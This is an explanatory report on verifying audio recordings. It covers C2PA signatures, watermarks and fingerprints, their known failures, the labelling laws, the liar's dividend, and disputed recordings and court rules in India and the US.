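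The app then lists the assertions in a document called a claim and signs it. Signing uses two linked numbers, called keys. The device keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate a signature from the claim. Anyone can use the public key to check that the matching private key signed this exact claim, but not to sign a new one. If a forger alters the claim or moves the signature to a different recording, the check fails.

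A public key doesn't identify its owner, so an organisation called a certificate authority issues a certificate, a signed statement that links the key to a product or company. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts. The app can also get a time-stamp from an independent service to show that the signature existed by a certain time. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, another program can add the time-stamp later if the recorder was offline. The app embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the WAV file as a manifest.

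The reporter then cuts the recording of the meeting down to a two-minute clip. An editing program that supports C2PA keeps the original manifest as part of the clip's history and adds a new one that lists the cut. The new manifest also contains the editing program's signature and a hash of the clip.

Someone who receives the clip can open it in a validator, a program that checks credentials. Young and colleagues describe the steps in their Microsoft study. The validator looks for a signed manifest, checks the signature, and checks that the signer's certificate traces back to the trust list. Then it recomputes the clip's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If someone has deleted a word since the reporter's edit, the hashes won't match.

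However, the validator can match only the newest manifest against the clip. It can't recompute the original's hash without all 40 minutes of sound, so the listener has to trust the editing program's record of what the reporter cut. For example, a signed history might have alerted viewers that the BBC had edited its clip of Trump's speech, but they would still have needed the full speech to see that the edit changed its meaning.

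### Which recorders can sign

Several common audio formats can carry a manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Supported file formats* lists WAV, MP3, M4A and FLAC for its free C2PA software, and version 2.3 of the standard, from December 2025, added OGG Vorbis. But a recorder that saves in one of these formats won't necessarily create a manifest.

Companies that add signatures at the moment of capture have concentrated on photographs. Young and colleagues list the Pixel 10 phone and cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon as recent examples, but no dedicated audio recorder. When Google introduced the Pixel 10's credentials, it described a camera app that attached them to JPEG photos. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers only still images as of December 2026. Someone who records a conversation on an ordinary phone today will probably get an unsigned file.

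Apple introduced a different system for photographs in September 2026, with the iPhone 18 Pro. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, whom Apple briefed before the launch, explains it in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). In an optional mode, the camera's sensor signs the raw image before any software can alter it. The phone stores the result as a kind of digital negative, which Apple's servers can later check and turn into a viewable picture signed by Apple. If a sensor's pictures start to look unlike anything it should physically produce, Apple can revoke them all. Gregory considers this the most reliable capture method so far. A microphone could in principle sign sound in the same way, before any app could change it.

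### What a valid signature leaves open

C2PA's specification defines authenticity as a set of facts that people can verify cryptographically as free from tampering. This is a narrower test than whether a device captured the recording from the event it is said to show. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026), an independent security analysis, describes C2PA as a source of provenance signals, not proof of authenticity, and says some promotional material has blurred the difference.

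The signer is often a product rather than a person. In the council example, the signature on the original identifies the recording app, not the council member who is speaking, and not necessarily the reporter who pressed record.

The signature also doesn't show that anyone was speaking in the room. If someone played a voice clone through a loudspeaker, the app would record and sign it correctly. Camera makers face the same problem when people photograph a screen, and Sony's cameras try to detect this by checking whether the subject is three-dimensional. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its checks look for photographed screens. A microphone doesn't measure depth, so a sound recorder would need some other test, and existing detectors are noticeably worse at catching fakes that have been replayed.

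Even a valid signature doesn't always show that a file is unchanged. C2PA lets software leave parts of a file outside the hash, for instance so that a photographer can remove a location later. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. They also replaced time-stamps without invalidating the signature, because the signed data doesn't refer to the time-stamp. Both tests used pictures, but people often dispute the time and place of a recording too.

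Validation can also fail when nobody has tampered with the file. Under the specification, a manifest with a trusted time-stamp is meant to remain verifiable indefinitely. But a picture from an Arizona state pilot project validated in January 2025, and the same file failed a year later. Golaszewski and colleagues blame such failures partly on expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A court might need to check a recording long after that.

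Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA isn't ready for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. That seems right if the signature is the only evidence, but a valid signature still makes casual tampering with the sound much harder and gives people a signer they can ask about the file. The researchers write that version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, though version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

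### How Nikon's camera signed a fake

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found that he could make the camera sign pictures it hadn't taken, and he signed an AI-generated image this way. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes an email in which Nikon told users that it had confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service.

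Horshack got the camera to attach a genuine signature to the wrong picture without breaking the cryptography, so the usual checks could not catch the problem. Nikon had to revoke the certificates, meaning that validators should no longer trust them. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension, so photographers who had done nothing wrong lost theirs too.

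Revocation works only if validators check for it. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted Horshack's fakes. In their April 2026 paper, Golaszewski and colleagues show that one of Adobe's tools reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. The paper dates Nikon's revocation to November 2025, although the press had reported Nikon's notice in September. Whichever date is correct, Adobe's tool still accepted the signature after Nikon had revoked the certificate.

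C2PA makes the revocation check optional, to protect privacy. A validator that does check must ask a server about a particular certificate, which could reveal what somebody is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a list of all revoked certificates would be more private, but the standard forbids that method.

C2PA has tried to make signatures more dependable by certifying products. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, applicants must describe how they protect their keys and prevent misuse. Each product gets one of two assurance levels, which is recorded in its certificate, so a validator could show users how secure the signer is. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the programme relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't examine their source code. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan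 (2026) demonstrated that a phone app at the higher assurance level could put a valid signature on an AI-generated image.

These failures all involved pictures, but signed audio depends on the same kinds of certificates and validators, so a flaw in a popular recording app could cause the same trouble. Anyone who relies on a signed recording should find out which product signed it and whether its maker has since reported a fault. If validators disagree, the signature should be investigated, but the recording isn't necessarily fake.

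### What survives when a platform re-encodes a clip

When the reporter posts the two-minute clip on a social network, the platform may convert it to a smaller file. The clip will sound much the same, but the hash will no longer match because the data has changed. C2PA calls the hash a hard binding because it is meant to identify one exact file. The platform may also discard the manifest. To help people find a lost manifest, the standard allows looser links called soft bindings, which can be watermarks or fingerprints.

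A watermark is a signal hidden in the sound that software can detect. It can hold a small amount of information, such as a number that leads to a stored manifest or a mark showing that an AI system made the clip. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a watermark for pictures that contains 256 bits, each a 0 or a 1. In an unmarked picture, the software would match about half of the bits by chance. The watermark was counted as present if at least three-quarters matched. If the bits in unmarked pictures behave like coin tosses, the chance of that many matching by accident is far below one in a trillion. A clear detection is therefore strong evidence that somebody put the watermark there, but it doesn't show who did.

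Watermarks can survive ordinary handling. Nemecek and colleagues compressed pictures, cropped them, and simulated sharing them as screenshots on social media. Their method, which used both the watermark and the manifest, still classified every picture correctly.

Audio watermarks do badly against someone trying to remove them. Young and colleagues cite a body of research, including 2025 work by O'Reilly and colleagues on speech watermarks, that achieved near-perfect removal with little loss of quality. A watermark might therefore survive a platform's compression and still fail to stop a determined forger. Attackers can also forge watermarks, for example by copying one from a synthetic clip onto a genuine recording, although Young and colleagues say this is difficult.

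Software calculates a fingerprint from general features of the recording, without adding anything to the sound, and stores it in a database so that it can recognise a slightly altered copy. But a small alteration can matter a great deal. If someone deleted the word "not" from the council recording, the fingerprint might hardly change. Different recordings can also have the same fingerprint, which is why Young and colleagues want a person to review important matches.

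| Method | Where the information is | After a platform re-encodes the clip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash in a signed manifest | Usually attached to the file | The hash no longer matches | Anyone can remove the manifest |
| Watermark | In the sound itself | Software can often still read it | Attackers can remove or forge it |
| Fingerprint | In a database | It usually still matches | It can miss small but important changes |

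C2PA calls a manifest a "durable Content Credential" if people can find it again through a watermark or fingerprint after it has become separated from its file. If the council clip had one, a listener could use a compressed copy from social media to find the reporter's signed version. The copy would still fail the hash check, so the listener would have to compare the two versions by ear or simply use the signed one.

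### When Microsoft would trust the result

Microsoft co-founded C2PA, but its study is frank about what the standard can't do. Young and colleagues considered what would happen if a company used a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They identified 60 combinations of results that a validator might get after various attacks and errors. Only 20 justified high confidence, and these came down to two situations:

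- The manifest is present, its signature is valid, and its hash matches the file.
- The manifest is missing, but a watermark leads to a stored copy of it whose hash matches the file.

Both require an exact match, so a clip that a platform has re-encoded doesn't qualify. The fingerprint never produces high confidence by itself.

The 60 combinations also apply only to media that a company generates and signs in a secure online service, a condition that is much harder for recordings of real events to meet. A company that runs a voice generator in its own data centre controls the whole process, so it can guarantee that the speech is synthetic, but it can't control what happens in front of somebody's phone. Signed provenance is therefore strongest when it shows that a clip is synthetic, whereas a person with a genuine recording usually needs to show that it is real.

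Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera or recorder can't provide high confidence. Whoever owns a computer can usually change any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Special hardware may stop the owner from copying the private key, but an altered program may still be able to use the key to sign something false. Young and colleagues recommend secure enclaves, protected areas of a device where other software can't interfere with the signing. This is easier on phones than on personal computers, because phone makers already restrict what owners can alter. Recording through a secure online service is an alternative, but they acknowledge that people in dangerous situations may have no reliable connection or may not want to use one.

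The study also describes "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. In one, someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly marks it as AI-modified, and people who see only that label may dismiss the whole picture. The same could happen to a voice recording after AI noise removal, perhaps without bad intent. Young and colleagues suggest showing people what changed and where. For a recording, a validator could identify the affected seconds and give access to the earlier version.

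In the opposite attack, someone removes the marks from an AI-generated picture and uses a stolen certificate to sign it again as though a camera had captured it. An up-to-date trust list can expose this if someone has reported the theft. Otherwise, the picture may pass as genuine.

A signer can also mislead people by leaving something out. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 pictures with AI, added a watermark marking them as synthetic, and signed them with a manifest that described an ordinary edit and didn't mention AI, which the standard allows. The manifest and the watermark each passed their own test, but comparing them showed that the picture's stated history was incomplete. By checking both, the researchers correctly sorted all 3,500 versions in their test. They had signed everything with a certificate they made themselves, so a validator that enforced C2PA's trust list should have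 flagged the signer as untrusted, but a company on the list could leave out the same detail. Someone checking a signed recording should therefore also look for an AI watermark, even if the signature is valid.

Young and colleagues recommend that public validators display only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic specialists. This would prevent some misunderstandings, but most people who checked a clip would learn nothing about it, at least for now.

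### Why a missing credential proves little

C2PA counts thousands of members and affiliates with live applications, but that number doesn't measure how many recordings have credentials. Young and colleagues expect that most files will have no usable provenance until the standard is more common. Synthetic media often lacks it too. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey of AI image generators in which only 38% had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels. They give no equivalent figures for voice generators, and free models run on personal computers can produce unmarked speech.

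Young and colleagues note that files can also lose their credentials later, because some social networks strip them during upload and anyone else can remove them. Re-recording a clip from a loudspeaker would produce a copy without them too. A clip that a user sends an assistant from a group chat may therefore lack a manifest even if the person who recorded it signed it properly.

A missing credential is weak evidence that a recording is fake when few genuine recordings have one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of genuine recordings reach the public with a valid credential showing that a device captured them, and that 0.1% of fakes do. Finding such a credential multiplies the odds that a clip is genuine by 20, while finding none barely changes them, multiplying them by about 0.98. If 90% of genuine recordings had credentials, a missing one would reduce the odds to about a tenth of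 what they were. The percentage has to come from similar recordings, because those from anonymous witnesses might still have no credentials even if broadcasters signed nearly everything.

Google cites research showing that when only synthetic content is labelled, people wrongly assume that anything unlabelled is real. The company therefore wants to distinguish media that carries verifiable proof of how it was made from media that doesn't. But Young and colleagues warn that as credentials become common, people may start to doubt anything without them, including footage of human rights abuses from people who had no access to the technology.

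### What a credential can reveal about its user

A detailed history can also expose the person who made a recording. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary filmmaker wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to an investigative newsroom anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. The history attached to her footage might identify her, even though she hasn't used AI. WITNESS raises this concern while generally supporting AI transparency rules.

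C2PA's specification lists privacy among its design goals. It strongly encourages developers to let users control whether a manifest includes certain information, and it allows them to remove assertions later if the manifest discloses the removal. C2PA (2025) also describes adoption as opt-in. These protections are reasonable, but the specification doesn't require developers to give users that control. Opting out may also be unrealistic for the filmmaker in the scenario, because her distributors insist that she use the software.

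Privacy can also conflict with security. A photo's location can be left outside the hash so that people can delete it later, but this also allowed Golaszewski and colleagues to insert a false location. They propose additional signatures so that someone could remove a detail but nobody could replace it unnoticed.

Apple's design shows that a device can prove a lot about a picture without identifying the photographer. Every finished Reference Image has the same Apple signature, and the system doesn't need the user's location. Gregory, who has also worked on C2PA's analysis of potential harms, considers the separation of trust from identity one of the main strengths of Apple's approach. A similar system for sound could help a witness show that a real device made a recording without revealing whose device it was, although the voices on the recording might still identify the witness.

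### What the labelling laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to synthetic audio, images, video and text. These marks must make the content detectable as AI-generated or manipulated, as far as technically feasible. A January 2026 summary of the law by Young and colleagues gave August 2026 as the starting date and the maximum fine as 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Masnick wrote in August 2026 that the rules had forced Anthropic to add watermarks to AI-generated text.

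California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, expanded by AB 853) also covers platforms and recording devices. The table lists the act's main duties with the dates Young and colleagues gave in January 2026, when the state was still amending it.

| From | Who has to act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI systems | Put a hidden mark in AI-generated or altered content, offer users a label that people can see or hear, and provide a public detection tool |
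| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it |
| January 2027 | Platforms that host generative AI systems | Don't knowingly offer a system that leaves out the required marks |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in California | Give users the option to include provenance data in what they capture |

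The duties on platforms and device makers would help people with genuine recordings most. If platforms stop discarding manifests, a signature made at the time of recording will be more likely to reach listeners. And if voice recorders offer signing as a normal option, ordinary users won't need specialist software. But the 2028 rule applies to devices made from that date, so older phones without signing will remain in use for years.

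Young and colleagues criticise parts of these laws. California requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", where feasible, but skilled attackers can remove even the best current watermarks. The platform rule could also lead companies to show users unsigned information that anyone can edit, such as a photo's date and location fields, and users might reasonably assume that the platform had verified it.

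Other countries have similar rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires providers to tell users clearly when AI has produced a voice that is hard to distinguish from a real one. China requires labels on synthetic content that might mislead people, and bans anyone from deleting or hiding the labels.

These laws mainly bind companies, and most AI providers will probably comply. But someone who has already downloaded a free voice-cloning model can keep using it without marking the audio.

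## What happens when a genuine recording is called fake

Few recordings carry a signed record of their origin and edits, so a person caught on a genuine one can claim that AI made it, and often nothing in the file will disprove the claim. Experiments suggest that this lie helps a politician facing a written report. Results are mixed for video, and the two main studies did not test audio alone. In real disputes, forensic answers have often come late or not at all. Vague suggestions of fakery have not impressed American judges, but the federal rules don't yet say how much evidence a party needs before a court must investigate whether a recording is fake.

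### How a false denial can help

Chesney and Citron expected the liar's dividend to grow as the public learned about deepfakes, because people who know fakes exist find a false denial easier to believe. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno later distinguished two strategies for benefiting from it.

In a strategy called informational uncertainty, the politician says there is so much false material around that nobody can know what to trust. This can work without convincing anyone that the recording is fake. Suppose a voter would abandon a politician only if she were at least 80% sure that he had made a remark. If the recording leaves her 90% sure and his denial lowers that to 70%, he keeps her vote, even though she still thinks he probably said it.

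The other strategy is oppositional rallying, in which the politician accuses his opponents of faking the recording to smear him. This gives his supporters a reason to defend him whether or not they believe the recording is real. One statement can easily use both strategies.

An innocent person might use either strategy too. For example, if Eiswert had blamed an enemy at work for the Pikesville clip, he would have been right.

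### Experiments on text and video

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Depending on the experiment, participants read about or watched video of a real scandal in which a former politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read a response that the researchers had made up, and the others read none.

Appealing to uncertainty and blaming opponents both won the politician more support than silence did against written reports, and false claims of misinformation also beat an apology. Schiff and colleagues concluded that false claims were largely ineffective against video, but Grohmann, Halle and Appel call the video results inconclusive in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. Appeals to uncertainty did no better than silence against video, but there were some signs that blaming opponents worked.

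Grohmann and colleagues suspected that the earlier study had underestimated the danger, because half of its videos were somewhat familiar to participants and people tend to believe things they have come across before. So in early 2024 they ran a new experiment with clips that participants were unlikely to know. They recruited through German-language social media and a survey-sharing site. After excluding careless answers, they had 182 participants, about 63% of them students.

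Each participant watched a genuine clip of an American state politician, either the speaker of the Texas House or a Connecticut state representative, slurring and pausing during a speech. Participants were asked to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. The table shows average ratings on two seven-point scales. On the manipulation scale, 4 means undecided.

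| Rating | Politician | After a deepfake claim | After an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability | Texas | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability | Connecticut | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated | Texas | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated | Connecticut | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The false claim raised leadership ratings by an average of 1.22 points, roughly one standard deviation, which is a very large effect for a single statement. It also added 0.94 points to belief that the video was manipulated.

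But in Grohmann and colleagues' statistical analysis, the belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the politicians' advantage (0.20 of 1.22 points). Even that share is uncertain, because people who already thought well of a politician may have been more willing to call the video fake.

The apology probably explains much of the rest. A video of someone slurring doesn't show why, and they might be ill or exhausted. A politician who apologises effectively confirms the accusation, so the experiment may have measured how much confessing harms a politician as much as how much lying helps. Grohmann and colleagues chose the comparison because an apology used to be the customary response to video evidence, and they suggest that later studies add a politician who says nothing. Schiff and colleagues did compare false claims with silence, and found little benefit against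 video. The two studies may therefore conflict less than they appear to.

People who watched the Texas clip and then read the politician's apology still averaged 4.09 on whether the video was manipulated, which is almost exactly undecided. This is also worrying, because the video was genuine and nobody in their version of the experiment had called it fake.

Neither study found that a false claim reduced general trust in the media. In the German experiment, people who thought the video was manipulated tended to trust the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20) and doesn't show which attitude caused the other.

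### What the experiments leave out

Neither study tested an audio-only recording. A listener has no face or lip movements to check, so a false denial might work better against audio than against video. Lavan and colleagues' listening experiments, described earlier, make this plausible, since people were much less willing to call real voices human when voice clones were mixed in. But no speaker in those experiments denied anything, and the participants knew that some voices might be synthetic.

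The studies are also old for this subject. Schiff and colleagues finished theirs before 2024, and the German one ran early that year, well before free software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. People may now be quicker to believe a denial, or they may have heard so many false ones that they ignore them. Grohmann and colleagues say nobody knows whether repeated claims eventually lose their effect.

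The German participants couldn't vote for either politician and had no party loyalty to defend, so the experiment provides little evidence about rallying. Participants also didn't see the further evidence that often emerges in a real dispute, such as a longer recording, a second witness or a forensic report. Dan's *Deepfakes as a democratic threat* (2025) found that journalists' fact-checks could reduce the harm from deepfakes. Fact-checks might also restore belief in a genuine recording that has been falsely denied, but that is a different task from removing belief in a fake one.

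Other experiments show that people can come to doubt genuine material even when no one has lied about it. In 2022 Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow reported that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos and no better at spotting fakes. Grohmann and colleagues cite similar findings that warnings about misinformation can make accurate news reports seem less credible. An assistant that attaches "this could be AI-generated" to every recording might have the same effect. Because the warning would apply to almost any clip, it wouldn't help the user judge whether the one they asked about is genuine.

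### The Thiagarajan recordings

In April 2023 K. Annamalai, then the Tamil Nadu leader of India's governing party, the BJP, released a recording of Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister and a member of the rival DMK. The voice said that people in the DMK had illegally amassed 300 billion rupees, then about $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan said the recording was fabricated. A few days later Annamalai released a second, clearer clip in which the voice criticised the DMK, and Thiagarajan rejected that one as well.

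The news site Rest of World had both clips tested with help from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, an expert network that WITNESS runs. The analysts couldn't tell whether the first clip was authentic, partly because its sound quality was poor. They judged the second authentic.

Thiagarajan had denied both clips, so his denial appears to have been false for one and may have been true for the other. The second result makes his denial of the first clip less believable but doesn't settle it, because a forger could release a fake alongside an authentic recording to make the fake look genuine.

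The denial didn't keep him in the finance ministry. In May 2023, before Rest of World published its findings, the chief minister moved him to information technology, which many people took as a demotion over the recordings. He stayed in the cabinet, however, and nobody can tell how he would have fared if he had admitted that the second clip was genuine.

### The Jarange clip

Manoj Jarange campaigns for reserved jobs and college places for the Maratha community in the Indian state of Maharashtra. On 22 October 2026 he played reporters a recording in which BJP figures supposedly discussed a payment of 5 billion rupees to him. The money had supposedly come through Shrikant Shinde, a member of parliament whose father, Eknath Shinde, is the state's deputy chief minister. Eknath Shinde leads Shiv Sena, the BJP's partner in the state government.

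Published accounts disagree about what the voices say. Mhamunkar (2026), in *Maharashtra Politics Erupts Over Manoj Jarange's ₹500 Crore Audio Clip*, reports that in the clip the money came from Eknath Shinde. According to a Hindi report by the news site swarnimpradesh (2026), in the clip the BJP gave Shinde the money to pass on. Mhamunkar dates the recording to October 2014, which looks like a misprint. Mid-Day's *Manoj Jarange says audio clip is genuine* (2026) dates it to 14 October 2024, and a BJP spokesman said the recording mentioned state elections held two years ago. If the 2024 date is right, investigators can check where the alleged speakers were that day.

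The BJP denied that the recording was genuine. Atul Bhatkhalkar, a BJP legislator whose voice is allegedly on the clip, told Mhamunkar's paper that it was AI-generated. Daily Pioneer's *Maharashtra minister denies BJP link to Jarange audio clip, seeks cyber investigation* (2026) quotes the minister Ashish Shelar calling it "fake and fabricated". Bhatkhalkar should know whether he took part in such a conversation, so his denial is first-hand testimony, though he has an obvious interest in giving it. Shelar's statement adds little to Bhatkhalkar's, because he was speaking for the party and, in the same remarks, asked for an investigation into how the recording came about.

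The party then moved from doubting the clip to blaming opponents. Hindustan Times' *BJP alleges Sanjay Raut faked AI audio on ₹500 crore payout* (2026) reports that the BJP accused Sanjay Raut, who belongs to a rival faction of Shiv Sena, of faking the clip with AI. The BJP also said the recording was meant to help Rahul Gandhi, a national opposition leader, and to divide the governing alliance. Schiff and colleagues call this tactic oppositional rallying. The accusation would count as a liar's dividend only if the recording was genuine.

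The other side was equally certain. According to Mid-Day's *Jarange rules out Sanjay Raut link in Rs 500 crore audio clip* (2026), Jarange called the clip 100 per cent authentic, ruled out any role for Raut, and said that people were using AI as an excuse to discredit it. But nobody has reported that Jarange was present at the conversation, so his claim is only as reliable as his source. Uday Samant, a Shiv Sena minister, said that the voices belonged to BJP leaders. He had a reason to want the clip investigated, since it accused his party leader's family.

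The state's chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis of the BJP, ordered a forensic examination. IANS's *Addl CP to head SIT to probe Jarange Patil's Rs 500 cr* (2026) reports that on 26 October the police formed a team of three officers to test whether the recording was authentic, trace its origin and identify every voice. These tasks are sensible because authenticity alone wouldn't establish who was speaking. *Manoj Jarange-Patil ₹500 Crore Audio Clip Row* (Mhamunkar, 2026) reports that Jarange questioned whether the officer in charge was impartial. His concern is reasonable, though not necessarily about that officer, because the team works for a government whose largest party denies the recording.

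The investigation was still going on on 4 November, and swarnimpradesh reported that Jarange had promised to tell the investigators who he got the clip from. No forensic result appears to have come out by early December.

Proving the clip authentic wouldn't prove that anyone paid Jarange. He and Eknath Shinde both deny the payment, and Jarange presents the conversation as evidence of a plot to silence him. By his account, the recording is real but what the people on it say is false. If a user asks whether Jarange took the money, an assistant that replies "yes, the recording is genuine" hasn't answered the question.

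### When experts say "manipulated"

A forensic result doesn't always end the argument either. For years, Indians have disputed recordings that allegedly link N. Biren Singh, a former chief minister of Manipur state, to ethnic violence there. *Biren Singh Audio Clips Manipulated, Says NFSU Analysis* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that India's National Forensic Sciences University found that the clips had been manipulated. *Audio clip linking former Manipur CM Biren Singh to Manipur violence* (Yadav, 2026) reports that the central government then told the Supreme Court they were clearly manipulated.

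In early 2025, however, the group seeking an inquiry had told the court that a private laboratory found a 93% probability that the voice was Singh's. Both findings could be correct, because someone can cut up a recording of a person's real speech. The Pikesville examiner also thought that a person had edited that clip by hand. "Manipulated" can mean anything from trimmed silence to invented sentences, so it matters whether the changes affected the disputed words. In August 2026 the court let the group see the university's report, so its own experts can at least try to find out.

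False claims that a recording is fake can come from people other than the person recorded. In September 2026, a community note on X, a user-written correction attached to a post, labeled a genuine video of the actor Mel Gibson as fake. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) traced the video to its original upload in the summer of 2025 and found press coverage of Gibson's remarks. Lead Stories also ran the video through six detection tools, all of which classified it as real. The upload and the coverage are stronger evidence than the tools' agreement, because the tools may share weaknesses. The note is also a problem for the view that assistants should put curated records first, because it would look like a correction to an assistant.

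### The Bass clip

On 3 December 2026, a 23-second recording appeared on VeniceIntel, a social media page about crime in Los Angeles. In it, a voice like Mayor Karen Bass's said the city could do without "a few gardeners and cooks" because more illegal immigrants would replace them. *Bass Blasts 'AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026) reports that John Alle, who founded a local campaign group, shared the recording and said "multiple AI" had verified it.

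Bass said the next day that the clip was fake and AI-generated. This may well be true, but as of 5 December nobody appears to have confirmed it independently. Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026) cites only the mayor's office. The other report calls the clip fake in its opening sentence, but it cites only Bass's statement and a warning from her team, which didn't identify the clip or where it came from, so the two articles together are no stronger as evidence than her own denial.

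Alle's claim is no better supported. He apparently didn't say which systems he used or what results they gave, and general AI models have done badly at recognising synthetic speech. Even if he asked several chatbots and they agreed with his claim, that would be very weak evidence for it.

The clip begins in the middle of a sentence about University of California campuses, so it is either an excerpt from a longer recording or a fake made to resemble one. If it is authentic, somebody should have the rest, and other people may have been in the room. VeniceIntel could say who supplied it. Bass's office could ask an outside examiner to compare the clip with recordings of her, although an examiner with only a compressed copy might not reach a conclusion.

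Los Angeles had already had one dispute over a cloned voice that autumn. Seedorff (2026) reports in *Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints* that in October, Bass's election rival filed complaints against a political spending group over an AI-generated voice that impersonated her. This makes Bass's explanation more believable than it would have been a few years ago, but it would also make a false denial more believable, so it can't settle whether her explanation is true.

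### How American courts handle a disputed recording

Courts can't leave a dispute over a recording's authenticity open indefinitely, so their rules specify who has to produce evidence and when. The Federal Rules of Evidence sometimes require an original recording, but they don't establish a general preference for recordings over witnesses. Someone who was in the room can still testify about a conversation from memory, even if a recording exists.

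Courts normally treat a copy as equal to the original, unless the other side raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the copy would be unfair. A person who suspects a splice can therefore press for the original file. If the original no longer exists, the court can accept other evidence of its contents, unless the party offering that evidence destroyed the original in bad faith. That exception probably wouldn't apply to a frightened witness who deleted the file from her phone after sending it to a lawyer.

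The party offering the recording must also authenticate it, in the broad sense courts use. In *Deepfakes on trial*, Runyon gives the example of calling a witness who knows the speaker's voice. Under Rule 901, the witness can have heard the voice at any time, in person or over a phone, as long as the circumstances connect it with that speaker. Voice cloning weakens this method because a witness can now sincerely recognize a speaker's voice in words the speaker never said.

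As Runyon explains, the judge usually asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording more likely than not authentic. If the evidence could reasonably support either side, the jury decides. A judge who thinks a recording is probably fake may therefore still have to let the jury hear it.

### Huang and Mendones

The best-known American example of a deepfake defence comes from a lawsuit against Tesla over the death of Walter Huang, whose car crashed in 2018 while he was using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system. His family wanted to use a recording of a 2016 conference interview in which Elon Musk praised the system's safety. Tesla's lawyers wouldn't confirm that the recording was authentic, because Musk was famous and a frequent target of deepfakes.

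In a tentative ruling in 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker called this argument "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people say what they liked in public and then avoid responsibility. She wanted Musk to answer questions under oath about whether he had made the statements. Runyon describes the case as a court's rejection of a challenge to video evidence, which is roughly right, but the ruling concerned what Tesla had to disclose before trial, and the parties settled in 2024 before any jury heard the recording.

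*Huang* was also an easy case on its facts. Musk had spoken on stage, in front of an audience, at an event that other people recorded. Tesla pointed out only that the video could be fake and presented no evidence that it was. The ruling is less helpful for a private phone call, where there is no audience and the person on the recording denies the words outright.

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, by contrast, the plaintiffs submitted a video of a supposed witness, and Judge Victoria Kolakowski concluded that AI had generated it. She had noticed a flat voice and a face that kept repeating the same expressions. In September 2025 she threw out the whole case as punishment. The plaintiffs objected that she had suspected the video was fake but had not proved it, and she refused to reconsider.

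The dismissal gives people a strong reason not to submit fakes, but the judge caught this one because it was crude. Her reasons wouldn't work against a good voice clone, and a judge who relied on the same kind of impression might also reject a genuine recording of someone who speaks in a monotone. Since courts can end a case over fabricated evidence, they could also penalise a party that knowingly calls genuine evidence fabricated. Federal civil procedure already requires lawyers who deny a claim to have some evidence for the denial, or to say that they lack the information to admit or deny it.

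### The proposed federal rules

Of two draft federal rules often discussed together, only Rule 901(c) deals directly with disputed recordings. A party claiming that AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. If it succeeded, the side offering the item would have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic. The rule would make it harder to challenge a recording as fake, and harder to get a recording before a jury once a challenge had met the first requirement.

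Rule 707 is about openly machine-generated evidence, such as an accident reconstruction. A party offering such evidence without an expert would have to show that it met the reliability standards for expert testimony. The rule would probably cover a deepfake detector's score, so a party could still use a detector but could not rely on the score alone.

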